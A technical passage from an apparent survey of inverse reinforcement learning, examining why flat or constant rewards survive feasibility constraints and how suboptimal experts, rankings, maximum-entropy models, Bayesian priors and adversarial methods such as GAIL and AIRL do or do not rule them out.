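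The learner cannot, in general, identify the person's reward if somebody else chooses the tasks. For example, the same task with R = 0 may come up every time, which is the ordinary inverse problem. The learner can still copy the first demonstration and make no further mistakes, so Amin and colleagues count mistakes instead. In each task the learner proposes a policy, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy's normalised return falls short of the optimum by more than ε.

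Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre, c. After each mistake, it computes v, the occupancy measure of the person's policy minus that of the proposed policy. It then keeps the candidates θ with (θ − c)·v ≥ 0 and encloses them in a smaller ellipsoid. The algorithm makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes, where d is the number of states minus one. For a 16-by-16 grid and ε = 0.1, the bound is more than 800,000. They also prove that some sequences of tasks force on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

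The person's complaint means that the right policy beat the proposal by more than ε. This is a strict difference, but the algorithm uses only part of that information. When R is zero, the proposal was optimal for c, so c·v is at most zero and the zero reward passes the test (0 − c)·v ≥ 0. The zero reward therefore stays in the ellipsoid after every mistake of this kind. The guarantee is about the learner's behavior, and a learner can behave well without having ruled out a flat reward.

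### A second expert who is slightly worse

More demonstrators in a single environment are often easier to find than more environments. For example, a racing team can record its test drivers and trainees as well as its professionals. *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies an observer who sees an optimal expert and several worse ones, and knows an upper bound ξᵢ on the loss of each worse expert i. The loss is the optimal expert's value minus the worse expert's, without the factor 1 − γ, and the bound must hold from every starting state.

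Poiani and colleagues prove that a reward is feasible exactly when it has the usual form, a value part minus a gap, and the discounted sum of the gaps along each worse expert's path is at most that expert's bound, ξᵢ. If a worse expert always takes one action in a state and the optimal expert never takes it there, the gap of that action can be at most ξᵢ. These bounds do not limit the gaps of actions that no worse expert takes, and a worse expert who copies the optimal one adds no constraint.

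The bounds are therefore upper limits on the gaps, and they remove the rewards that put the expert furthest ahead. In the two rooms, a novice who heads for A and stays there deviates from the expert at every step, and its loss from either room is y − x. With ξ = 0.5, the feasible triangle shrinks to the strip where y − x lies between 0 and 0.5. This removes more than half of the triangle, including the corner x = −1, y = 1, but leaves every flat reward. Poiani and colleagues draw a similar example with a single choice between two actions and rewards between 0 and 1. There, a bound of 0.5 removes the quarter of the set in which the expert's action is most clearly better.

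The smaller set is less ambiguous, as their title promises. If the bounds are true, it is also closer to the truth, which helps an observer who needs to know how bad a mistake is. It doesn't help an observer who wants to avoid a flat reward, because a reward drawn at random from the strip will on average favour the expert less than one drawn from the whole triangle.

The bounds have to come from somewhere, and Poiani and colleagues derive them for three cases. A worse expert may have planned with a different discount factor γ′, may have learned its policy in an environment with different transition probabilities, or may simply follow a policy close to the optimal one. These bounds are loose. For the first case, the bound is

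ξ = 2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)).

With γ = 0.95 and γ′ = 0.9, this bound is 20. That is the largest possible loss when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound rules nothing out. The third bound is equally uninformative for two deterministic policies that differ in even one state.

Reversing the inequality can rule out flat rewards. If the observer knows that the worse expert loses at least ξᵢ from every state, the same sums of gaps must be at least ξᵢ. In the two rooms this means y − x ≥ ξ, which no flat reward satisfies. Poiani and colleagues point out that the most useful demonstrators also change. When the loss has an upper bound, they behave differently from the expert but do almost as well, and when it has a lower bound, they do badly.

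An observer who knows each loss exactly learns even more. Suppose the worse expert always takes an action that the optimal expert avoids, and loses exactly ξ from every state. The gap of each of those actions must then be ξ(1 − γ). With enough such experts, the observer knows every gap, and only the value part is undetermined. The value part matters in a new building, so even this observer may not know how to plan there. Also, no reward can make the loss exactly ξ from every state if the two experts behave identically in even one state.

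Extra demonstrators do not reduce the worst-case number of samples needed to estimate the set. With S states and N actions, that number is still on the order of SN(log(1/δ) + S)/(ε²(1 − γ)²) for accuracy ε and failure probability δ, the same as with one expert. The observer may need many more samples when a worse expert rarely takes some of its actions, because the upper bounds on the number of samples depend on how often it takes them.

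### Ranked and failed demonstrations

A ranking of the demonstrators gives less information than their losses. If one policy ranks above another, we know only that the difference in their returns is above zero, which remains true even if the reward is scaled down to a billionth of its size. For the same reason, a failed demonstration gives a useful lower bound on the difference only if somebody states how bad the failure was, or if the method itself pushes the two returns apart.

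Castro and colleagues' method, RankIRL, sorts demonstrators into ranks and looks for feature weights, with length at most 1, that maximise the sum of the margins between neighbouring ranks. The constraints require only that a higher rank not score below a lower one. Weights of zero satisfy them, so only the objective moves the solution away from zero. Because the objective sums the margins, RankIRL may leave two ranks tied if that widens the gap between two others.

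Castro and colleagues tested their method on a 16-by-16 grid where the true reward, hidden from the method, was higher in even rows than in odd ones. They gave the method an optimal policy and three ranks of worse ones. The learned reward was higher in the even rows, and the resulting policies did at least 20% better than those from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. But they had designed the lower ranks to differ in which rows they avoided, so the ranking already indicated which rows were better. Their application suggests that rankings might come from recorded behavior instead of a designer. They used GPS records from 5,000 taxis in Hangzhou to rank drivers by the proportion of the day they spent without a passenger.

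### Learning from imperfect demonstrators alone

The methods of Poiani and colleagues need one optimal expert. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues drop that requirement. They have K demonstrators, all of whom may be imperfect, and a declared bound εₖ on the suboptimality of each. As before, rewards must be non-negative and add up to one. A reward r is in the joint feasible set if some function V of the state satisfies

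V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] ≥ r(s,a) for every state and action,

(1 − γ) Σ μ₀(s) V(s) − Σ dₖ(s,a) r(s,a) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k,

where dₖ is the occupancy measure of demonstrator k. Kim, Zhang and colleagues' program for one expert had the same two conditions. The limit that V sets on returns doesn't depend on the demonstrator, so one V serves them all, and each new person adds a single linear constraint. The joint set is the intersection of the sets that the demonstrators define separately.

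Each constraint can only remove rewards. A new demonstrator removes at least one exactly when some reward in the current set makes that demonstrator worse than its declared bound. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's bound is below α/Z, where Z is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time that the new demonstrator spends on other pairs.

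The proof uses a reward equal to 1/Z on every visited pair and zero elsewhere. All earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, but the newcomer falls short by α/Z, so the new constraint excludes it. In the two rooms, if the first demonstrator was the usual expert, the reward is ½ for moving out of A and ½ for staying in B. If the newcomer stays in A, then α = 1 and Z = 2, so any bound below 0.5 excludes the reward. As with Poiani and colleagues, the constraint removes a reward that strongly favoured the expert but leaves the constant reward.

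Imperfect demonstrators may not even show which room is better. Suppose the rooms are worth x = 0 and y = 0.4, and the only demonstrator stays in A for one step before moving to B for good. Its normalised return is 0.75x + 0.25y, which falls short of the best possible return by a quarter of the difference between the rooms, whichever room is better. A correct bound of 0.1 on this shortfall therefore admits every reward in which x and y differ by at most 0.4, in either direction. Adding a second demonstrator who stays in A forever, with a correct bound of 0.2, rules out none of these rewards.

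### When the true expert's set comes back

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues measure success by the unobserved true expert's greatest suboptimality under any reward in the joint set. If this mismatch is zero, the true expert is optimal under every reward in the set. They assume throughout that the declared bounds are correct, so the set excludes no target reward.

Their first guarantee depends on how closely a mixture of the demonstrators matches the true expert. For a mixture in any proportions, the mismatch is at most the average of the demonstrators' bounds, weighted by those proportions, plus the total absolute difference between the mixture's occupancy measure and the true expert's. For the dawdler this difference is 1, so the guarantee gives no information, because no policy can fall short by more than 1 when the rewards add up to one.

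The second guarantee is meant for demonstrators who are all far from optimal but between them cover the ground. Take any bad reward, under which the true expert falls short by more than δ. Suppose there is also a good reward, under which the expert is optimal, and a demonstrator k with two properties:

- Under the good reward, k falls short by an amount within δ of its declared bound, without exceeding it.
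- The expert's lead over k is larger under the bad reward than under the good one.

Under the bad reward, k's suboptimality is the expert's suboptimality plus the expert's lead over k. The first term is more than δ and the second is more than εₖ − δ, so k's suboptimality exceeds its bound εₖ, which rules out the bad reward. If every bad reward has such a demonstrator, the mismatch is at most δ. For any positive δ, a finite number of demonstrators can be enough.

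Flat rewards limit both guarantees. Suppose the true expert is suboptimal by M under some reward. Mixing that reward with a constant one, so that only a fraction s of it remains, multiplies everyone's suboptimality by s. Suboptimality was at most 1 before mixing, so the mixture satisfies every constraint if s is no larger than the smallest declared bound, but the true expert is still suboptimal by sM.

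The mismatch can be zero only if some bound is zero or the expert is optimal under every reward. A valid bound of zero means that the demonstrator is optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues describe conditions for exact recovery under sufficient coverage, but with a finite number of demonstrators, those conditions can hold exactly only if at least one demonstrator is optimal.

They also construct cases in which older methods go wrong although their first guarantee is nearly perfect. For a maximum entropy method, which fits one reward to everyone's behaviour, they add many demonstrators who choose the worse of two options. These demonstrators have bounds of 1, so they exclude nothing from the feasible set, but the fitted reward favours the worse option because most demonstrators chose it. For T-REX, which fits a reward to ranked demonstrations, they use three options, and the first is best.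 One demonstrator always takes the first option, two nearly always take the second, and one takes the third. The only rankings are that each of the first three demonstrators did better than the last, and T-REX gives the second option all the reward.

The T-REX case is less damaging than it looks, because the feasible-set method was given more information. It was given a declared bound of zero for the first demonstrator, which means that person is optimal. T-REX was not given a ranking that places this person above the two who prefer the second option. The feasible set is correct here, but it still contains the constant reward.

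### Three steps against flat rewards

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues propose three additions to deal with the constant rewards that their constraints admit.

The first is a penalty on state-action pairs that no demonstrator visits. It requires V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] to exceed r(s,a) by at least δ on every such pair. A policy that spends a share m of its time on these pairs then has a suboptimality of at least δm − min εₖ, where εₖ is the declared suboptimality bound for demonstrator k. The penalty works well when one of these bounds is zero, but it may have no effect when all the demonstrators are imperfect. Under a constant reward, raising V by the same amount everywhere creates equal slack on all pairs and uses up that much of each demonstrator's bound. The constant reward therefore still satisfies the constraints whenever δ is no larger than min εₖ.

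A larger δ can exclude the true reward. If the best behaviour includes actions that none of the demonstrators knew about, the penalty applies to those actions too. If the true expert spends a share m of its time on such actions, no remaining reward can make it optimal once δm exceeds the smallest bound.

The second addition uses known differences in performance. If demonstrator i is better than demonstrator j by at least a given amount, the reward must give i a return at least that much higher than j's. These amounts add up, so if one demonstrator beats a second by 0.1 and the second beats a third by 0.2, the returns of the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.3. Any positive amount excludes all flat rewards, including the disguised ones that comparisons of short recordings can miss, because the condition applies to complete returns.

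The observer lacked this information about the two imperfect demonstrators in the rooms. The dawdler beats the one who stays in A by 0.25(y − x). If the observer knows that this lead is at least 0.05, then y − x is at least 0.2, and the earlier bounds limit it to at most 0.4. The observer then knows that B is better, and roughly by how much, even though neither demonstrator acted well.

The third step is to choose the reward that maximises the demonstrators' average lead over a baseline policy, the criterion that Kim, Zhang and colleagues had used for a single expert. The baseline must be worse than the demonstrators. The dawdler and a policy that acts at random both spend three quarters of their time in A. If rewards assign one number to each room, the dawdler's lead over the random policy is zero under every reward, so all rewards score equally on this criterion.

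### A grid with portals

The first experiment uses a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that offer shortcuts. An agent can move in four directions or choose "in", which takes it through a portal if there is one in its cell and otherwise does nothing. Each demonstrator behaves as if the portals it doesn't know about were not there. In one version, the first demonstrator knows one portal, the second knows two, and so on up to the twentieth, who knows them all and is optimal. In the other version, each demonstrator knows one different portal, so adding demonstrators covers more portals without improving the quality of the demonstrations.

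Each demonstrator supplied 100 recordings of 40 steps, and all had a declared bound of 0.1. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues compared their program, with the baseline criterion as its objective, to a maximum entropy method. They report the suboptimality of the true expert under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

| | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Improving demonstrators, feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
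| Improving demonstrators, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Growing coverage only, feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Growing coverage only, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The growing-coverage result is more impressive because no demonstrator in the data knew more than one shortcut. However, a constant reward would score a perfect zero on this measure, so the figures show that the true expert does well under the learned reward, but not that others do badly.

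Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues say that their second guarantee predicts the improvement from coverage, but it cannot explain the size of that improvement. Choosing "in" in an ordinary cell does nothing, and no demonstrator does it. A reward for choosing "in" in one central cell can be diluted with a constant reward until the best policy beats the demonstrators by exactly 0.1. The diluted reward satisfies all 20 constraints, and the true expert also falls short of the best policy by 0.1. The constraints alone therefore cannot guarantee a mismatch below 0.1, so the values of 0.043 and 0.002 must be partly due to the baseline criterion. The paper's simple condition for shrinkage does not apply here either. With a bound of 0.1, it requires that earlier demonstrators visited fewer than ten state-action pairs, but the agents start from all over a grid of 400 cells.

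### Arithmetic with tools

For larger problems, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues replace the linear program with a loss function for training neural networks. The loss decreases as the average lead over the baseline grows, and it penalises constraint violations. A variant learns each action's advantage directly, without separate networks for r and V, and penalises positive advantages.

They tested this variant on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with arithmetic questions that require a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "multiply". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one of the five tools and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The baseline wrote "unknown" every time. After training on 2,000 questions, the model scored two answers to each of 200 new questions, one correct and one with a single wrong tool name. The win rate is the proportion of questions on which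 the correct answer scored higher.

Over ten runs, the method's average win rate was 0.702, rising from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. The maximum entropy method averaged 0.323. A constant reward would score 0.5 if ties count as half a win, so the method did better than a flat reward, while the maximum entropy method did worse. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues attribute its failure to fitting the pooled behaviour of people who were mostly wrong.

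The set-up favoured the proposed method, though. The demonstrators differ from the baseline only where they name the right tool, so maximising the lead over this baseline isolates what each demonstrator knows. The paper describes the baseline answers as an ingredient of the proposed method only, so the maximum entropy method apparently did not have that information. The experiment also scored finished answers and did not train a model to produce better ones. Neither experiment includes the penalty on unvisited pairs or the known performance differences, so the one addition that supplies a strict condition from data remains untested.

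### Who supplies the bounds?

The main limitation Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge is that the user must know how suboptimal each demonstrator can be. If the user doesn't know, they suggest tuning the bounds on suboptimality, starting with generous values and lowering them gradually while watching the constraint penalties and the performance on validation data. They call for more principled methods and leave the efficiency of the neural version, the choice of optimiser and the extension to online learning for later work.

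Flat rewards weaken half of that advice because, as in the program for one expert, the user gets no warning when the bounds are too strict for the true reward. The user can then detect the error only through validation performance, and measuring that requires some independent knowledge of which behaviour is better. A user with such knowledge might make better use of it by specifying a minimum difference between two demonstrators, which would exclude the flat rewards directly.

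## Do probabilistic models of the expert rule out flat rewards?

A flat reward passes the earlier tests because an agent that optimises it may do anything, including what the expert did. Probabilistic models of the expert remove this freedom by assuming that the expert chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but not always, and picks at random when indifferent. Under these assumptions, an expert who favours one action must have a preference.

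### Better actions more often

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, is the best-known model of this kind. In its usual form, the expert maximises the return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus at each step is λ times the entropy of the expert's choice, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when the expert always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. Researchers call λ the temperature. The best policy is then

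π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), with V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ),

where Q and V now include the bonuses to come.

Under the zero reward, all actions have the same Q-value, so the model predicts uniformly random behaviour. It predicts the same for constant rewards and for the disguised flat rewards that consist only of a value part, because they give every policy the same return and leave only the entropy to maximise. In the two rooms, the model therefore gives each action a probability of 1/2 at every step under any completely flat reward. If the expert takes the right action in 18 of 20 recorded choices, a reward under which the model predicts 90% right actions makes this record about 1,600 times as probable as any flat reward does.

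The bonus also repairs the objective that compares the expert with all policies at once, which gave every feasible reward a score of zero. With the entropy term it becomes

max over r of min over π of [return of the expert − return of π − λ × entropy of π].

Suppose λ = 1 and the expert always takes the right action. Under a flat reward, a policy that chooses actions by coin toss now beats the expert, and the normalised score is −log 2 ≈ −0.69. Under x = −1, y = 1, the score rises to about −0.31. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that this max-min problem has the same solutions as maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions, provided the observer knows the expert's behaviour exactly. With finitely many recordings and random transitions, the two can differ, and only the max-min problem is sure to remain convex.

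### What the error rate reveals

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao and colleagues describe all the rewards that fit an expert of this kind. If the expert takes every action with positive probability and the temperature is 1, they are

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

where V is any function of the state. For other temperatures, λ multiplies the logarithm.

This is the earlier formula for feasible rewards with −log π(a|s) in place of the gap g(s,a). For an optimal expert, the gap only had to be non-negative, but here the expert's behaviour determines it, so only V is free.

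Since −log π(a|s) is positive even for the best action, the useful quantity is its difference between two actions. This difference equals the soft action gap, Q(s,a\*) − Q(s,a) = log(π(a\*|s)/π(a|s)). Suppose the expert in the two rooms takes the right action 90% of the time. The gap is then log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the reward depends only on the room, the gap is again 0.5(y − x), so the reward for B must be about 4.4 higher than for A.

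| Share of right actions | Soft action gap | y − x |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 9.19 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 13.81 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

When the share is 50%, the gap is zero and the model returns a flat reward. As the share approaches 100%, the gap grows without limit, so no finite reward fits the perfectly consistent expert of the earlier sections. Real data can easily look perfectly consistent, for instance when an observer sees an expert in some state ten times and it does the same thing each time. The likelihood then keeps rising as the gap grows, so the method needs a bound or a penalty to keep the gap finite. With rewards between −1 and 1, the most likely reward for a perfectly consistent expert in the two rooms is x = −1, y = 1, which is also the largest-margin reward.

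The gap is also harder to measure for better experts, because the estimate depends on their rare mistakes. With 100 recorded choices, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.33 when the expert is right 90% of the time and about 1.0 when it is right 99% of the time. In their main theorem, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recordings. But they scale the error in each direction by how sharply the fit worsens in that direction. Changes to the value part don't affect the fit, so they don't count as errors, and errors in the gap count for little when the expert is nearly perfect.

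### Temperature and scale

The policy depends only on the reward divided by the temperature λ. A temperature of 1 with y − x = 4.4 predicts the same behaviour as a temperature of 0.01 with y − x = 0.044. The observer therefore can't distinguish a careless expert with a strong preference from a careful expert with a weak one. Cao and colleagues assume that λ is known.

A probabilistic model can therefore rule out an exactly flat reward and still recover one that is nearly flat. Under the model, the expert has a preference and the reward gaps have a fixed size relative to λ, but the user chooses λ. A tiny λ gives tiny gaps, and an ordinary planner with no entropy bonus may then be unable to distinguish the actions, just as with a flat reward.

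A temperature that is too high causes a different problem when rewards are bounded. In the two-room example with one reward per room, if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and λ = 1, the largest possible gap is 1, so the model predicts right actions at most 73% of the time. No reward in this range can reproduce the expert's 90% unless λ is at most about 0.46.

### What fixes the value part

The choice of V still determines how the reward behaves in a new environment. Setting V to zero gives the reward log π(a|s), which is about −0.11 for the expert's usual actions and −2.30 for its mistakes. This reward only restates the policy, and a planner using it in the second building, where the actions are swapped, stays in A. Restricting the reward to one number per room leaves only rewards with y − x = 4.4, which send the planner to B.

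A second environment can serve the same purpose without that restriction. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the expert in two environments identifies the reward up to a constant if the environments are "value-distinguishing", meaning that a value part from the first can equal one from the second only if at least one of the value functions is constant. The two buildings are value-distinguishing. When the expert was optimal, watching it in both buildings showed only that B was at least as good as A. If the expert instead goes for B 90% of the time in both, and λ is 1, the observer learns that B is worth 4.4 more, whatever action the agent takes there. Observing the expert under two discount factors in one building would also work. However, if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

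Observing the expert at different time steps can serve the same purpose as observing it in a second environment, if the task has a fixed number of steps and the reward function stays the same throughout. At the last step, no future remains except a known final reward, so the expert's choices reveal only differences in immediate reward. One step earlier, they reveal differences in immediate reward plus the value of what follows. Cao and colleagues prove that such a task identifies the reward up to a constant if the available actions lead to sufficiently varied patterns of state visits. In the two-room example, two steps are enough.

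*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* deals with rewards that do change over time, where the value part has a free number for every state at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for simple rewards among those that fit. One version of their method looks for the reward with the fewest changes. It works backwards from the last step, extending an interval for as long as a single reward can explain the expert's behaviour in it, and then starts a new interval. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes.

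The other version assumes that the rewards at all steps are mixtures of the same few unknown features. If each step's reward forms one column of a matrix, this matrix has low rank. Minimising the rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is a convex problem.

They tested the first version on a 5-by-5 grid with 50 steps, five actions and five changes of reward. Given the expert's exact policy, the algorithm found every change. When it had to estimate the policy from recorded trajectories, it needed 8 million of them to find all five changes. It found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. The formula contains the logarithm of each action's probability, so a small error in the estimate for a rare action becomes a large error in the reward.

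For the second version, they learned a reward in an open grid and used it to plan in a grid with barriers. They scored each planned policy by how well it predicted behaviour that was optimal under the true reward. Their method scored −1.252, close to the −1.250 of a planner that used the true reward. A maximum entropy method with one reward for all steps scored −1.324, and a method that lets the reward drift over time scored −1.355. Copying the policy from the open grid scored −1.285, better than either of these two methods. However, both were applied to a problem where the reward did change over time. All methods also received the expert's exact policy, so the test gives little evidence about the effect of sampling error.

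### Adding a prior

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning infers a probability distribution over rewards. The observer starts with a prior, which is how plausible each reward is before seeing any behaviour, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the recorded actions under that reward. The likelihood usually comes from a model like the one above, in which better actions are more probable. Dividing each product by the total over all rewards gives the posterior distribution. To train an agent, the user still has to choose one reward, typically the most probable one or the posterior mean.

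These two can be far apart. Suppose the prior is uniform over rewards between −1 and 1 for each room, λ is 1, and the expert takes the right action ten times out of ten. The likelihood increases with y − x, so the most probable reward is the corner x = −1, y = 1. The posterior mean also takes in all the weaker preferences that could have produced the same ten choices, and its y − x is about 1.07. Before any data arrive, the posterior mean is zero in both rooms, which is a flat reward.

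A prior centred on zero pulls the estimated reward towards a flat one when the prior is narrow or there is little data. For example, if each room's reward has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the expert is right 90% of the time, the most probable y − x is 1.84 after 10 choices, 3.68 after 100 and 4.30 after 1,000. The likelihood alone would give 4.39. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and 10 choices, the most probable y − x is only 0.04. With that reward, the model predicts that the expert is right 50.5% of the time, so the reward is practically flat. In a large problem, the prior has this effect mostly in states that the expert seldom visits.

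Under a normal prior, the zero reward is never the most probable one here, but it can be under a prior with a sharp peak at zero, such as the Laplace prior. The Laplace density is proportional to exp(−|x|/b), so its logarithm gives the same penalty on absolute values that Ng and Russell used. After nine right choices out of ten, the most probable reward is exactly zero in both rooms whenever b is at most 0.5. The posterior mean still favours B, which is a reason to prefer the mean to the most probable reward under such a prior.

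More data weaken the prior's effect on the gaps but never its effect on the value part. Suppose the reward may depend on the action, each of the four entries has the same normal prior centred on zero, and the observer knows the 90% expert's policy exactly. The most probable reward, which is now also the posterior mean, is the smallest one in Cao and colleagues' set:

| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
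| Room A | −1.32 | 0.44 |
| Room B | 1.32 | −0.44 |

This reward is far from flat, and the expert clearly outperforms the alternatives under it. But in the second building, a planner will choose "move" and remain in A, collecting 0.44 at every step. The prior determined this value part, and more recordings from the first building would not change it.

### A discriminator with nothing left to tell apart

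Adversarial methods train two models against each other. In Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), or GAIL, a classifier called the discriminator estimates whether a state-action pair came from the expert or the learner. The learner receives more reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. As the learner improves, the discriminator trains on the learner's new behaviour.

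For a given learner, the best possible discriminator outputs dₑ(s,a)/(dₑ(s,a) + d(s,a)), where dₑ and d are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner. In the two-room example, the original expert always moves to B and stays, and suppose the learner starts out acting at random. The output is then 0.57 for moving out of A, 0.8 for staying in B, and 0 for the other two actions. This signal is useful because it shifts the learner towards the expert's behaviour. Once the two occupancy measures are equal, the output is 0.5 for every pair the expert visits, so the reward is the same for all of them. There are no data to determine the output for the remaining pairs.

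This is not a problem for imitation. GAIL looks for the policy whose occupancy measure has the smallest Jensen-Shannon divergence from the expert's. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero when they coincide. GAIL then keeps the policy, not the discriminator. But someone who wants a reward for a new environment no longer has one once training succeeds. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives this as the reason GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward.

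Their own method, AIRL, builds the learner's policy into the discriminator:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)),

where π is the learner's current policy and f is the function to be learned. When the learner matches the expert, D is again 0.5 everywhere. Now that requires exp f(s,a) = π(a|s), so f(s,a) = log π(a|s). The discriminator's output is constant while f still distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

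This f is the reward with V = 0, which only restates the policy. To separate the reward from the value part, Fu and colleagues give f the form

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g (here a reward estimate, not the action gap) depends only on the state, and h absorbs the value part. For the 90% expert in the two rooms, the only solution has g(B) − g(A) = 4.4, and h is the soft value function up to a constant. They prove in general that g is the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

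The last condition excludes some ordinary-looking environments. In a building where every action takes the agent from the east wing to the west wing or back, no state in one wing has a link to any state in the other. Subtracting 1 from the reward in the east wing and adding γ in the west changes every policy's return from a given start state by the same amount. AIRL therefore cannot determine whether this difference between the wings is part of the true reward, even though the reward depends only on the state.

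Fu and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 in a single state. The version with a state-only g recovered this reward. After they changed the effects of actions, planning with the recovered reward still gave optimal behaviour, while the version whose reward could depend on actions did only slightly better than acting at random. In a second test, they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run and then disabled two of its legs. The state-only reward led to a new gait that scored 130, less than half the 316 reached by training on the true reward. GAIL's old policy scored −59.

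Restricting the reward to states worsens performance in the original environment. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions and 892 with a state-only reward. GAIL scored 1,643. The reward is informative because the entropy model keeps f from being flat and the restriction to states makes it transferable, not because of the adversarial game.

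### Likelihood without an adversary

Adversarial training is often unstable, and since about 2020 several methods have dropped it. They alternate between slightly improving the policy under the current reward and slightly adjusting the reward, raising it where the expert spends more time than the learner and lowering it where the learner spends more. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) show in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* that a range of these methods maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions, some with an extra penalty. As in the maximum entropy model, an expert who doesn't act at random therefore rules out flat rewards.

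They also offer what they describe as the first formal guarantee of stability, which is that the likelihood never falls if the learner finds the exact optimal policy at each update. Each update maximises an approximation of the likelihood minus a penalty Cε, where ε is the largest change to any entry of the reward and C is a constant. But their formula makes C at least 2N/(1 − γ)², where N is the number of actions, and a change of size ε can raise the approximation by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The penalty always outweighs the gain, so a learner that follows the rule exactly never changes the reward. The guarantee therefore holds trivially, even for a learner that starts at the zero reward and stays there.

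Chen and colleagues note that C is often so large that the updates become too small. Their practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces it with a coefficient that adapts during training, so the guarantee no longer applies. PIRO still performs well. Given one expert demonstration with a simulated four-legged robot, it produced a policy with a return of 5,967, compared with 5,926 for the expert, 5,383 for the best competing method and less than 1,000 for GAIL and AIRL. On a harder task, manipulating a pen with a robotic hand, it scored 254, compared with 1,063 for the expert and at most 45 for the other methods.

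These scores are the trained policy's returns under the true reward, so they measure how well the methods imitate the expert. A reward that restates the expert's policy could do equally well. There is less evidence about the rewards themselves. On a 7-by-7 grid where the true reward depended only on position, PIRO recovered a similar pattern. In a lunar-landing simulation, Chen and colleagues added wind after training and report that planning with the learned reward usually still worked, but they give no success rate.

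### When the expert errs in some other way

All these methods distinguish the expert's policy from other policies by assuming that the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the reward it loses. The earlier criteria didn't need this assumption, and the recorded demonstrations rarely provide a way to check it.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that some common types of expert don't fit the entropy model. An epsilon-greedy expert, for example, takes the best action except on a fixed share of steps, when it picks at random. The paper notes that such an expert reveals only which action is best, not how much better it is. Suppose the expert has three options and takes the best one 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. At λ = 1, the entropy model returns a gap of log 18, or about 2.9, between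 the best option and each of the others, though one of them may be almost as good as the best and the other far worse.

Even when an expert's chance of making a mistake depends on how much reward the mistake loses, the inferred reward varies with the form of that dependence. The same paper shows that other strongly convex penalties on the policy could replace the entropy term, each leading to a different reward. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared action probabilities, the gap between two actions is the difference between their probabilities. An expert who is right 90% of the time then has a gap of 0.8, and one who is right 99% has a gap of 0.98. Under the entropy model, the same improvement more than doubles the gap.

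Sometimes no reward fits the expert's behaviour exactly. In the two rooms, a reward that depends only on the room predicts the same error rate in both, so none fits an expert who is right 95% of the time in A and 60% of the time in B. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the method then targets the reward whose predictions are closest to the expert's behaviour in Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution predicts another. Here that reward predicts right actions 81% of the time in both rooms. It still favours B, but its gap of 1.4 is too small to match the expert's behaviour in A and too large to match that in B.

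Systematic mistakes cause more serious errors. If someone prefers B but is slow to leave A, and stays there on 70% of steps, the model infers a preference for A. The maximum entropy baseline made the same error when most of the demonstrators made the wrong choice.

The model can also infer a preference where there is none. Suppose a caretaker doesn't care about either room but, out of habit, chooses "move" in A and "stay" in B 90% of the time. The true reward is zero, but the estimated reward is 4.4 higher for B than for A. More recordings from the same building make this estimate more precise without correcting it. In the second building, we would predict from the estimated reward that the caretaker heads for B, but the habit would keep the caretaker mostly in A.

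## How can one tell whether a chosen reward is informative?

A quick way to judge an evaluation measure is to compute its score for the zero reward. If that score is good, the measure can't distinguish an informative reward from a flat one.

### What the usual scores give the zero reward

The expert's suboptimality is a perfect zero under any constant reward. It therefore tests whether a reward is feasible, not whether it is informative.

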